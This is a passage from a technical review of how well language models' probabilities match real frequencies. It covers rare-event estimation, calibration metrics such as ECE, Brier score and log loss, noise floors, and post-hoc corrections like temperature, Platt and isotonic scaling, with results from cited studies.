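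The model's readings must also change enough when the true probability changes. In one of Dixon's examples, the model's log-odds are only a twentieth of the true log-odds. Each true probability still produces a different reading, but a reading of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 50%, while a reading of 51% corresponds to 69%. Ordinary sampling error would make such readings useless. In Dixon's simulations with 400 draws per case, a weaker response raised the typical error from 0.165 to 0.503, measured on a transformed scale. Cutting the draws to 100 while keeping the stronger response raised it only to 0.327.

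For a test on real models, Dixon wrote 520 short market reports and asked GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini to choose a code for a favourable, weakening or crisis market. Dixon calculated the exact posterior for each report from a synthetic model of how evidence arises. The interface returned at most 20 token probabilities, but the three codes together held at least 0.9999998 of the total probability. Dixon fitted the correction on 240 reports and tested it on 100 others. The correction received the language model's probabilities but not the evidence, because with the evidence it could have predicted the posterior without using those probabilities.

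| Model | Divergence before | Divergence after | Most likely state correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.1898 | 0.0390 | 65.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1513 | 0.0366 | 72.0% | 79.8% |

The divergence is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior. In one test report, earnings were strong, credit was easy to obtain and the economy was growing, but funding was normal and volatility was elevated. GPT-4.1-mini gave "weakening" a probability of 97%, perhaps because the prompt's definition of a weakening market mentioned both normal funding and elevated volatility. The corrected distribution gave "favourable" a probability of 81%, compared with 94% in the exact posterior. Regions designed to contain the exact posterior 90% of the time did so for 94 of the 100 test reports with GPT-4.1-mini and 90 with GPT-4o-mini.

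The improvement is large, and most of it needed little data. With only 30 reports for fitting, GPT-4.1-mini's average divergence was already down to 0.0449. But the experiment had advantages most users won't have. One synthetic process generated all the reports, and its exact posteriors were available for fitting, while an insurer usually knows only whether each claim turned out to be fraudulent. Both models also returned token probabilities, which many newer reasoning models do not. The result is a good reason to think that poor raw probabilities can contain recoverable information, but a new prompt, model or type of evidence would need its own test.

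### Outcomes too rare to count

Some outcomes are too rare for ordinary sampling. An outcome with probability $\mu$ occurs on average once in $1/\mu$ runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026), and even a million runs would often miss a one-in-a-million outcome.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having oversampled them. It tends to fail when the search finds none. Another approach fits a distribution to the network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits, and calculates the probability under that idealised distribution.

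Later work splits the rare event into stages, each with a stricter threshold than the last. If a tenth of the remaining samples pass at each stage, five stages reach a probability of one in 100,000 without any single stage being rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to activations in transformers of one, two and four layers, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, its method beat Wu and Hilton's best activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. The older method tends to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

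*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) works with partly written responses instead, repeatedly shifting the sampling budget towards those that look likely to end in the rare event. The method uses signals from inside the network, so it needs an open model, like the activation methods.

Closed models leave fewer options, one of which is to extrapolate from a smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) found that the risk from the most dangerous queries follows a power law in the number of queries. When misuse risk at 90,000 samples was forecast from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. That is useful for planning but far too coarse for matching a base rate.

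In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the staged method to closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They use a separate open model to turn random numbers into prompts, keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, and generate variations on those. They could estimate the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. This probability applies only to prompts built this way, and they warn that it doesn't estimate how often such responses occur in real use. An insurer therefore couldn't compare it with a base rate for actual claims.

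## Measuring how far the probabilities are from the frequencies

A user can check a probability for a single case only against the outcome, but can compare a model's output proportions directly with the target distribution. The two comparisons require different measures. Chance variation affects both, and in a small sample it can look like model error.

### Scoring probabilities for single cases

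Suppose an insurer investigates 100 flagged claims and finds that 30 are fraudulent. One model gave every claim a 30% probability of fraud. Another gave 90% to each of the 30 fraudulent claims and 10% to each of the 70 honest ones. The second model is far more useful because its high probabilities identify every fraudulent claim, but the first does better on the most common measure of calibration.

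A reliability diagram groups cases into bins of similar probability and plots each bin's observed frequency against its average probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. The first model has a single point, on the diagonal at 30%. The second has one point at a probability of 10% and a frequency of 0%, and another at a probability of 90% and a frequency of 100%.

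The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar o_m - \bar p_m\right|$$

Here bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ cases, with average probability $\bar p_m$ and observed frequency $\bar o_m$. The ECE is 0 for the model that always assigns 30% and 0.10 for the other model. For questions with more than two answers, researchers usually compute the ECE using only the probability of the model's top answer, so errors in the other probabilities can go unnoticed.

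The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

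Assigning 30% to every claim gives a Brier score of $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. The other model is off by 0.1 on every claim, so its Brier score is 0.01.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an event has a true chance $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

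which is lowest when $p = q$. Log loss works like the loss in pretraining, so its expected penalty for a wrong probability is a KL divergence.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives a fraudulent claim a 1% probability of fraud, the squared error for that claim is 0.980 and the log loss is 4.6. At 0.01%, the squared error rises only to 0.9998, but the log loss doubles to 9.2. At 0%, the log loss is infinite, and one such mistake makes the average infinite even over thousands of cases. An evaluator who raises such answers to a minimum of, say, 0.1% should report that minimum, because the result may depend heavily on it.

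The Brier score also splits into three parts. If the model uses several distinct probabilities $p_k$, each for $n_k$ cases with observed frequency $\bar o_k$, and the overall frequency is $\bar o$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

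The calibration term is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate cases with different outcomes, and more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on the cases. (If a bin mixes different probabilities, the three parts no longer add up exactly.)

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
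| Always 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

### Why matching the base rate is not enough

The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate of the test cases. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call this the "climatological forecast" and note that it is perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions. It is a natural minimum standard, and the Brier skill score measures the improvement over it:

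$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar o(1-\bar o)}$$

The skill score is 0 for the model that always outputs 30% and 0.95 for the one that outputs 90% or 10%. A negative value means the user would do better to use the base rate instead of the model's probabilities.

Raw Brier scores are easy to misread without this comparison. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, always forecasting 1% scores 0.0099, which looks excellent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on prediction-market questions, describes a score of 0.20 as good calibration. However, on questions with a base rate of 28%, always forecasting 28% also scores about 0.20.

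Averaging scores over questions with different base rates can also hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. Always stating the right base rate scores 0.149 overall, and predicting every rare event perfectly lowers that only to about 0.125. A forecaster who knew only the base rate of the rare events could improve as much by calling the 50% questions correctly 72% of the time and stating 72% confidence. An insurer that cares mainly about rare frauds should therefore score them separately from more balanced questions.

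Language models do not always beat the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. On questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, always forecasting the base rate scored about 0.216. Four Claude models, since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11–15% better than the base rate. Qwen2.5 32B, an older open model, scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and the 7B version scored 0.234, significantly worse.

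Even the Claude models' margin may overstate their forecasting ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, so it may have included some of the answers. Beating the base rate is also a weak test where a better forecast exists. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more demanding test, comparing models with the probabilities implied by market prices.

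### The case for and against ECE

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a model's probabilities are. The worked example shows the problem, because the 90%-or-10% model could lower its ECE from 0.10 to zero by discarding all its information about the claims. Many researchers try to solve this by reporting accuracy alongside ECE, but then there is no way to choose between two models when one has lower ECE and the other has higher accuracy. A proper scoring rule combines both qualities in one number.

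Such conflicts arise with language models. Estienne and colleagues point to published results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in which new calibration methods had the best ECE but the original probabilities had the best Brier score. The methods had made the probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Estienne and colleagues would choose the system with the lower Brier score.

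A miscalibrated model can also be better than a calibrated one. In a simulation, Ferrer and Ramos compared a classifier that exaggerated its probabilities with a perfectly calibrated classifier that separated the classes less well. The two tied on log loss, and the exaggerating one had a better Brier score. Ferrer and Ramos prefer log loss as a default, particularly for high-stakes uses, because the Brier score gives little weight to errors at extreme probabilities.

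The best argument for ECE is that it limits the extra cost of taking the probabilities at face value when making decisions. Suppose the insurer investigates every claim with a fraud probability above a threshold $\tau$, where an unnecessary investigation costs $\tau$ and a missed fraud costs $1-\tau$. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that, at any threshold, the average cost of this policy exceeds that of the best possible rule based on the same probabilities by at most the ECE. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that ECE also limits the loss in every other decision with bounded payoffs, although the limit is loose.

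The guarantee doesn't cover how informative the probabilities are. If the model gave every claim a 30% probability of fraud and the insurer's threshold were 50%, the insurer would investigate nothing, and missed frauds would cost it 0.15 per claim on average. No rule based on a constant 30% could do better, so an ECE of zero is correct. With the 90%-or-10% model, the insurer's average cost would be zero.

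ECE is also easy to interpret, which is why *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports it despite its faults. An ECE of 0.10 means that the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average. This helps someone who already has a model and wants to know whether to take its probabilities literally. But for choosing between models, Ferrer and Ramos have the stronger case. Even for a fixed model, the average may be the wrong thing to check. Flores and colleagues point out that an insurer with one threshold mainly needs the probabilities near that threshold to be right.

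Ferrer and Ramos would reserve calibration measures for diagnosis, and they propose one called calibration loss. To compute it, the user fits a correction to the model's probabilities on separate labelled cases, applies it to the test cases and records how much the log loss or Brier score improves. A large improvement means the model was miscalibrated in a way the correction can fix, but a small one can mean either that the model was well calibrated or that the correction was a poor choice.

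### Comparing output proportions

For output proportions, the user compares the model's outcome distribution $p$ with the target $q$. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

Total variation distance equals the share of outputs that would have to change to match the target. It is also the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes. If a model's total variation distance from a survey is 0.10, the probability it gives to any set of answers is within ten percentage points of the survey frequency.

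Total variation distance ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a polling firm's target for a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", is 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. One model moves ten percentage points from "neutral" to "agree", and another moves ten from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Both have a total variation distance of 0.10 from the target, although the second distorts opinion much more.

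Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move by how far it has to move. For ordered outcomes one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares $P_k$ and $Q_k$, the totals up to each point on the scale:

$$W(p, q) = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

This gives 0.1 steps for the model that moved answers to the next category and 0.4 for the one that moved them across the whole scale. The user has to choose the distances, and treating "agree" and "strongly agree" as one step apart is an assumption. Total variation is safer for outcomes with no natural order, such as religions.

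KL divergence with the target as its first argument is infinite for the model that never answers "strongly disagree". This is useful if the model cannot produce the answer, but an estimate from a sample is also infinite whenever a rare answer is missing from the sample by chance. KL divergence is therefore better suited to exact token probabilities than to counts. Adding a small number to every count makes the estimate finite, but the result depends on the number added.

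### The noise floor

Even a perfect sampler rarely matches its target exactly. If someone flips a fair coin $N$ times, the number of heads $X$ will usually differ a little from $N/2$. For a coin with probability $q$ of heads, De Moivre's formula, which *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation* (2026) restates, gives the average difference:

$$\mathbb{E}|X - Nq| = 2\nu(1-q)\binom{N}{\nu}q^{\nu}(1-q)^{N-\nu}, \qquad \nu = \lceil Nq \rceil$$

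In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 50 by 3.98 on average, so the observed frequencies have an expected total variation distance of about 0.04 from the 50/50 target even though the coin is perfect.

The noise floor rises quickly with the number of outcomes. A model that chooses among the 50 US states with equal probability would show an average distance of 0.27 after 100 draws, because chance would leave some states out and repeat others. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) shows that, for any target $q$, the expected distance after $n$ draws is at most $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \sqrt{q(x)/n}$, which is 0.35 for the states.

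Arabi and colleagues therefore report excess total variation, which is the measured distance minus the average distance for a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. The user can estimate that average by simulating many samples of the same size from the target. In their test, with 500 draws for each of 100 targets, a small Qwen model had a median excess of 0.589, so chance explains almost none of its error.

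Subtracting the noise floor gives a perfect sampler an average score of zero, but it understates moderate errors. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a true distance of 0.10 from a fair one. Over 100 flips its measured distance averages 0.101, because the count of heads is above its expected value about as often as below it, and subtracting 0.04 leaves only 0.06. The excess can also be negative. Reporting the range of a perfect sampler's results also helps. A fair coin stays within 0.10 of its target in 96% of samples of 100 flips, so 60 heads in one sample are not enough to show that a model is biased.

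### Bins, sample size and newer measures

The same noise affects ECE, because each bin's observed frequency is an estimate. Consider a perfectly calibrated model that gives probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. With ten bins, its ECE would average about 0.03 on 1,000 cases and 0.10 on 100. To find the noise floor for a real model, the user can assume its probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes from them many times and compute the ECE of each simulation.

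Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide real errors, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose a bin holds 100 claims assigned a fraud probability of 65% and 100 assigned 75%. If 75 claims in the first group and 65 in the second are fraudulent, the average probability and the observed frequency are both 70%. The bin therefore adds nothing to the ECE, although every probability in it is off by ten points.

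*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best balance comes from increasing the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the sample size. That suggests roughly 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 20 for 8,000. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 11 bins for 1,000 questions and puts equal numbers of cases in each, because bins of equal width can be almost empty and make comparisons between models misleading. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from one bin to the next.

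The calibration error of stated probabilities is particularly sensitive to bin edges because models repeat a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, since most of its stated confidences were values such as 95 and 100. Giving each common value its own bin avoids arbitrary edges. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found that the choice of bins can change which model looks better under the usual binned confidence error.

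No choice of bins solves the problem completely. If every case has a different probability, the user sees only one outcome for each and cannot separate error from chance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE, however large the sample. The usual assumption is that cases with similar probabilities have similar errors.

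Their own measure, rankECE, uses that assumption without any bins. The user sorts the cases by probability, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's and averages the products:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1})$$

In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are due to chance and their products average zero. If the probabilities in some range are consistently too low, neighbouring errors tend to both be positive, so their products are positive on average. The resulting estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error on average, and it is only slightly lower when the calibration error changes gradually.

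Rossellini and colleagues' Cutoff Calibration Error instead keeps a guarantee for decisions. It also starts from the sorted cases, finds the range of probabilities in which the predicted and actual numbers of events differ most, and divides that difference by the number of cases. It would be 0.05 in the bin whose errors cancelled. It limits how much more someone can lose by trusting the probabilities than by following any rule that acts only above or only below some threshold.

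Bairaktari and colleagues remove that restriction with a measure called SCDL, provided that the user rounds the probabilities before acting on them. Halving the sampling error takes roughly four times as much data for SCDL and eight times as much for binned ECE. SCDL seems the better choice on theoretical grounds, but ECE will probably remain common because so many earlier results use it.

Another aim is truthfulness, which means that forecasters who know the true probabilities cannot expect a better result by reporting something else. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) achieves this by splitting the cases in two at a random cutoff, squaring the total error on each side and averaging over cutoffs. However, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that exact truthfulness is incompatible with certain guarantees for decisions.

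Ferrer and Ramos's objection applies to all of these measures. A model that always states the base rate is calibrated, so measuring its calibration more accurately will still give an error of zero. A model can also have a good overall result without being calibrated within every subgroup. The choice of measure should depend on what the user wants to find out.

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
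|---|---|---|
| Which model gives better probabilities? | Log loss or Brier score | Use the same cases for both models |
| Do the probabilities improve on the base rate? | Brier skill score | The base rate may be a low bar |
| Where are the probabilities too high or too low? | Reliability diagram | Bins with few cases are unreliable |
| How far off are the probabilities on average? | ECE, or a newer calibration measure | Compare with the noise floor |
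| How much would a correction help? | Calibration loss | Fit the correction on separate cases |
| What share of the outputs is wrong? | Excess total variation | It understates moderate errors |
| How far along a scale are the outputs displaced? | Wasserstein distance | The user chooses the distances |
| Does the model rule out something that should occur? | KL divergence, target first | It needs exact probabilities |

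## Correcting probabilities with labelled outcomes

Post-hoc correction adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model. The user collects cases with known outcomes, fits a function that corrects the model's probabilities on those cases, and applies it to new ones.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Classifiers gave unreliable probabilities long before language models existed. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) cites examples from support vector machines to deep neural networks. For language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a well-known early result from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (a 2023 model) as evidence that instruction tuning and training on human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

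Later open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised the ECE by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Together they raised it from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own. Presenting the same answer as the user's is easy to try before fitting anything, and it lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

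*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence on 22,267 factual questions. Five base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each, and their instruction-tuned versions gave between 560 and 2,061. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. For example, an answer made of three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a geometric mean of 0.9 but a probability of 0.73. Wordier answers might therefore explain part of the increase. In a separate comparison of three model pairs, however, the instruction-tuned versions made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when given the base models' prompts.

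Further supervised fine-tuning can reverse damage to calibration from reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that it lowered the average ECE of Qwen3 models, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, to 0.034.

Some newer closed models are overconfident and others are underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished four-option questions and state a probability of being right. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better, scoring 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

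*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports similar differences on a chart-reading quiz, though the quiz had only 34 underlying questions. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9% and Fable 5's averaged 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, and it was right 84.3% of the time. Each model therefore needs its own correction, because one that helps an overconfident model would worsen an underconfident model's calibration.

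### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number $T$, just as the sampling setting does, but the user chooses the $T$ that minimises log loss on labelled cases:

$$p'_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If only probabilities are available, their logarithms can replace the logits, because the two differ by a constant that the softmax removes.

Suppose a model gives a claim a 95% probability of fraud, which is odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 4.36 to 1, or about 81%. Fraud is still the more likely outcome, so the claim keeps its label and the model's accuracy stays the same.

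Temperature scaling also leaves any bias towards one class in place. If the model learned from data in which half the claims were fraudulent, while the true rate is 1%, a claim it gives a 95% probability of fraud has correct odds of 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. No temperature can take the 95% below 50%. Raising the temperature increases probabilities below 50%, which here should fall. At a temperature of 2, a 20% probability of fraud rises to 33%, although the correct figure is about 0.25%.

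### Platt scaling and affine scaling

Platt scaling corrects this bias by adding a constant to the log-odds. For two outcomes, with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$,

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The scale $a$ has the same effect as $1/T$, and the bias $b$ shifts every case towards one outcome. With $a = 1$ and $b = -4.6$, the 95% becomes 16%. Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, according to *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025). To correct a model's confidence in its answers, the user treats "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes.

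A stated probability of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the user has to replace it with something like 1% or 99% first. Some implementations avoid this by putting the probability into the formula directly, as $\sigma(ap + b)$. But no choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves all probabilities unchanged, so this version distorts even a perfectly calibrated model.

For $K$ classes, the same idea becomes an affine map, which multiplies the log probabilities by weights and adds biases:

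$$\mathbf{p}' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \ln \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b})$$

The simplest useful version has one scale for all classes and a separate bias for each. Vector scaling also gives each class its own scale, which, according to *probly* (2026), lets it correct errors that differ between classes. Matrix scaling fits every entry of the table $A$, so a class's corrected score can depend on the probabilities of all the other classes. With 77 classes, it has 6,006 parameters, compared with 154 for vector scaling. According to *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), matrix scaling can overfit drastically without regularisation, a penalty on parameter values that the data do not clearly support.

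### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original probability should never produce a lower corrected one. It sorts the labelled cases by probability and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose five cases, from the lowest probability to the highest, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method merges those cases and gives each the average of the two outcomes. The corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

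This method can correct a distortion of almost any shape, for example in a model that is underconfident at low probabilities and overconfident at high ones. But it can give the same corrected probability to cases that had different ones, which loses information. A few cases at the end of the scale can also produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log loss infinite if even one such prediction is wrong. With more than two classes, the user fits a separate function for each class and rescales the results to sum to 1.

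| Method | Parameters for $K$ classes | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | General over- or underconfidence | Bias towards a class |
| Platt scaling | 2 (two classes only) | The same, plus a constant bias | Distortions of other shapes |
| One scale, $K$ biases | $K+1$ | The same, for several classes | Confidence errors that differ by class |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | Confidence errors that differ by class | Confusion between particular classes |
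| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | Confusion between particular classes | Few in principle, but it overfits |
| Isotonic regression | No fixed number | Any distortion that preserves the order of cases | Cases in the wrong order |

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, though none on language models. For two classes, Platt scaling on log-odds was among the three best methods. For several classes, a regularised version of matrix scaling came first and vector scaling was also in the top three, but ordinary matrix scaling was barely better than scaling with a single temperature. Methods that sort probabilities into bins scored well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. On one large group of two-class tasks, no method consistently beat the original probabilities, so the user should always test "no correction" as an option.

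### Class probabilities from two language models

Estienne and colleagues tested these corrections in January 2026 on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models classified film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), news by topic (AG News), encyclopedia articles by subject (DBPedia), forum posts by newsgroup (20 Newsgroups) and bank customers' questions by intent (Banking77). The main score was normalised cross-entropy, which divides a model's log loss by the log loss of always forecasting the class frequencies. Lower scores are better, and a model that scores 1 does no better than forecasting the base rates.

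Without correction, Llama scored above 1 on four of the five tasks and Qwen on three. The worst score was 3.62, for Qwen on Banking77. Both models' labels were better than their probabilities, with fewer errors on every task than a system that always chose the most common class.

The table gives Llama's scores with the smallest and largest sets of labels. "Affine" means one scale and a bias for each class, and "combined" means fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling.

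| Task (classes) | Labels | Uncorrected | Affine | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 32 / 512 | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| AG News (4) | 32 / 512 | 1.49 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| DBPedia (14) | 56 / 896 | 2.01 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 80 / 1,280 | 1.09 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.34 |
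| Banking77 (77) | 154 / 2,464 | 2.24 | 0.60 / 0.48 | 1.05 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.11 |

Temperature scaling did significantly worse than affine scaling. Fitting only the biases, without a scale, worked better than temperature scaling but not as well as full affine scaling. Estienne and colleagues conclude that much of the error came from a mismatch between the class frequencies implicit in the model and those of the task. For example, AG News has almost equal numbers of articles in its four classes, so a model that favours one class needs a bias term to correct for this.

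Affine scaling needed few labels. On Banking77, 154 labels, an average of two per class, cut Llama's score from 2.24 to 0.60, and sixteen times as many cut it only to 0.48. Scaling barely helped on SST-2, where Llama often got the sentiment wrong, because a function of the model's probabilities cannot add information about a review that those probabilities lack.

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's errors because it changes how the model reads the text. Estienne and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights without changing the original ones. On SST-2, fine-tuning on 32 labels cut Llama's errors by two-thirds but worsened its normalised cross-entropy from 0.80 to 1.00. Training continued until the model fitted its few examples almost perfectly, and this overfitting led it to give extreme probabilities to new reviews, including those it got wrong. Stopping the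 training earlier gave better probabilities but more errors.

A temperature can correct this overconfidence, but not if the user fits it on the examples used for fine-tuning. The model's high confidence is justified on those examples, so the fitted temperature would be about 1. Reserving some examples for the temperature solves that problem but leaves fewer for fine-tuning. Estienne and colleagues get around this in three stages:

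1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled cases.
2. Fit a temperature to that model's probabilities on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on all the cases, and apply the temperature from stage 2.

The procedure assumes that both fine-tuned models are about equally overconfident. It worked well in nearly every test. With the largest sets of labels, Qwen's scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.29. A single temperature was also the best correction after fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning had already removed the bias between classes.

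The exception was Qwen on SST-2 with 32 labels. Its original score was already 0.32, and affine scaling raised it to 0.43, fine-tuning to 0.45 and the combination to 0.53. The combination estimated its temperature from only about ten reviews. With 512 labels, it lowered the score to 0.20. Estienne and colleagues caution that these results apply only when the prompt and the type of text stay the same.

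### Forecasts and human disagreement

Platt scaling gives the same correction to every question with the same original forecast. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, whose correction also depends on the question. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, receives the question and a larger model's stated forecast, and outputs a Beta distribution over the event's probability, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean, $\hat p = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

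Training minimises the sum of two losses for each question:

$$-\bigl[y \ln \hat p + (1-y)\ln(1-\hat p)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(h \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $h$ is a histogram of human forecasts. The first loss is ordinary log loss, which depends only on the mean. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, so the outcome cannot distinguish them, although Beta(30, 20) is much narrower. The human forecasts provide information about the spread, because close agreement favours a narrow distribution. (In the experiments, a mixture of five Beta distributions replaces the single one, so the output can have several peaks when opinion is divided.)

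Dai and colleagues collected 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The calibrator learned from 7,824 questions resolved before April 2025. Another 1,917, resolved by July, served to choose settings and fit the simpler corrections, and 1,614 later ones formed the test. With forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, the results were as follows:

| Method | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
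|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

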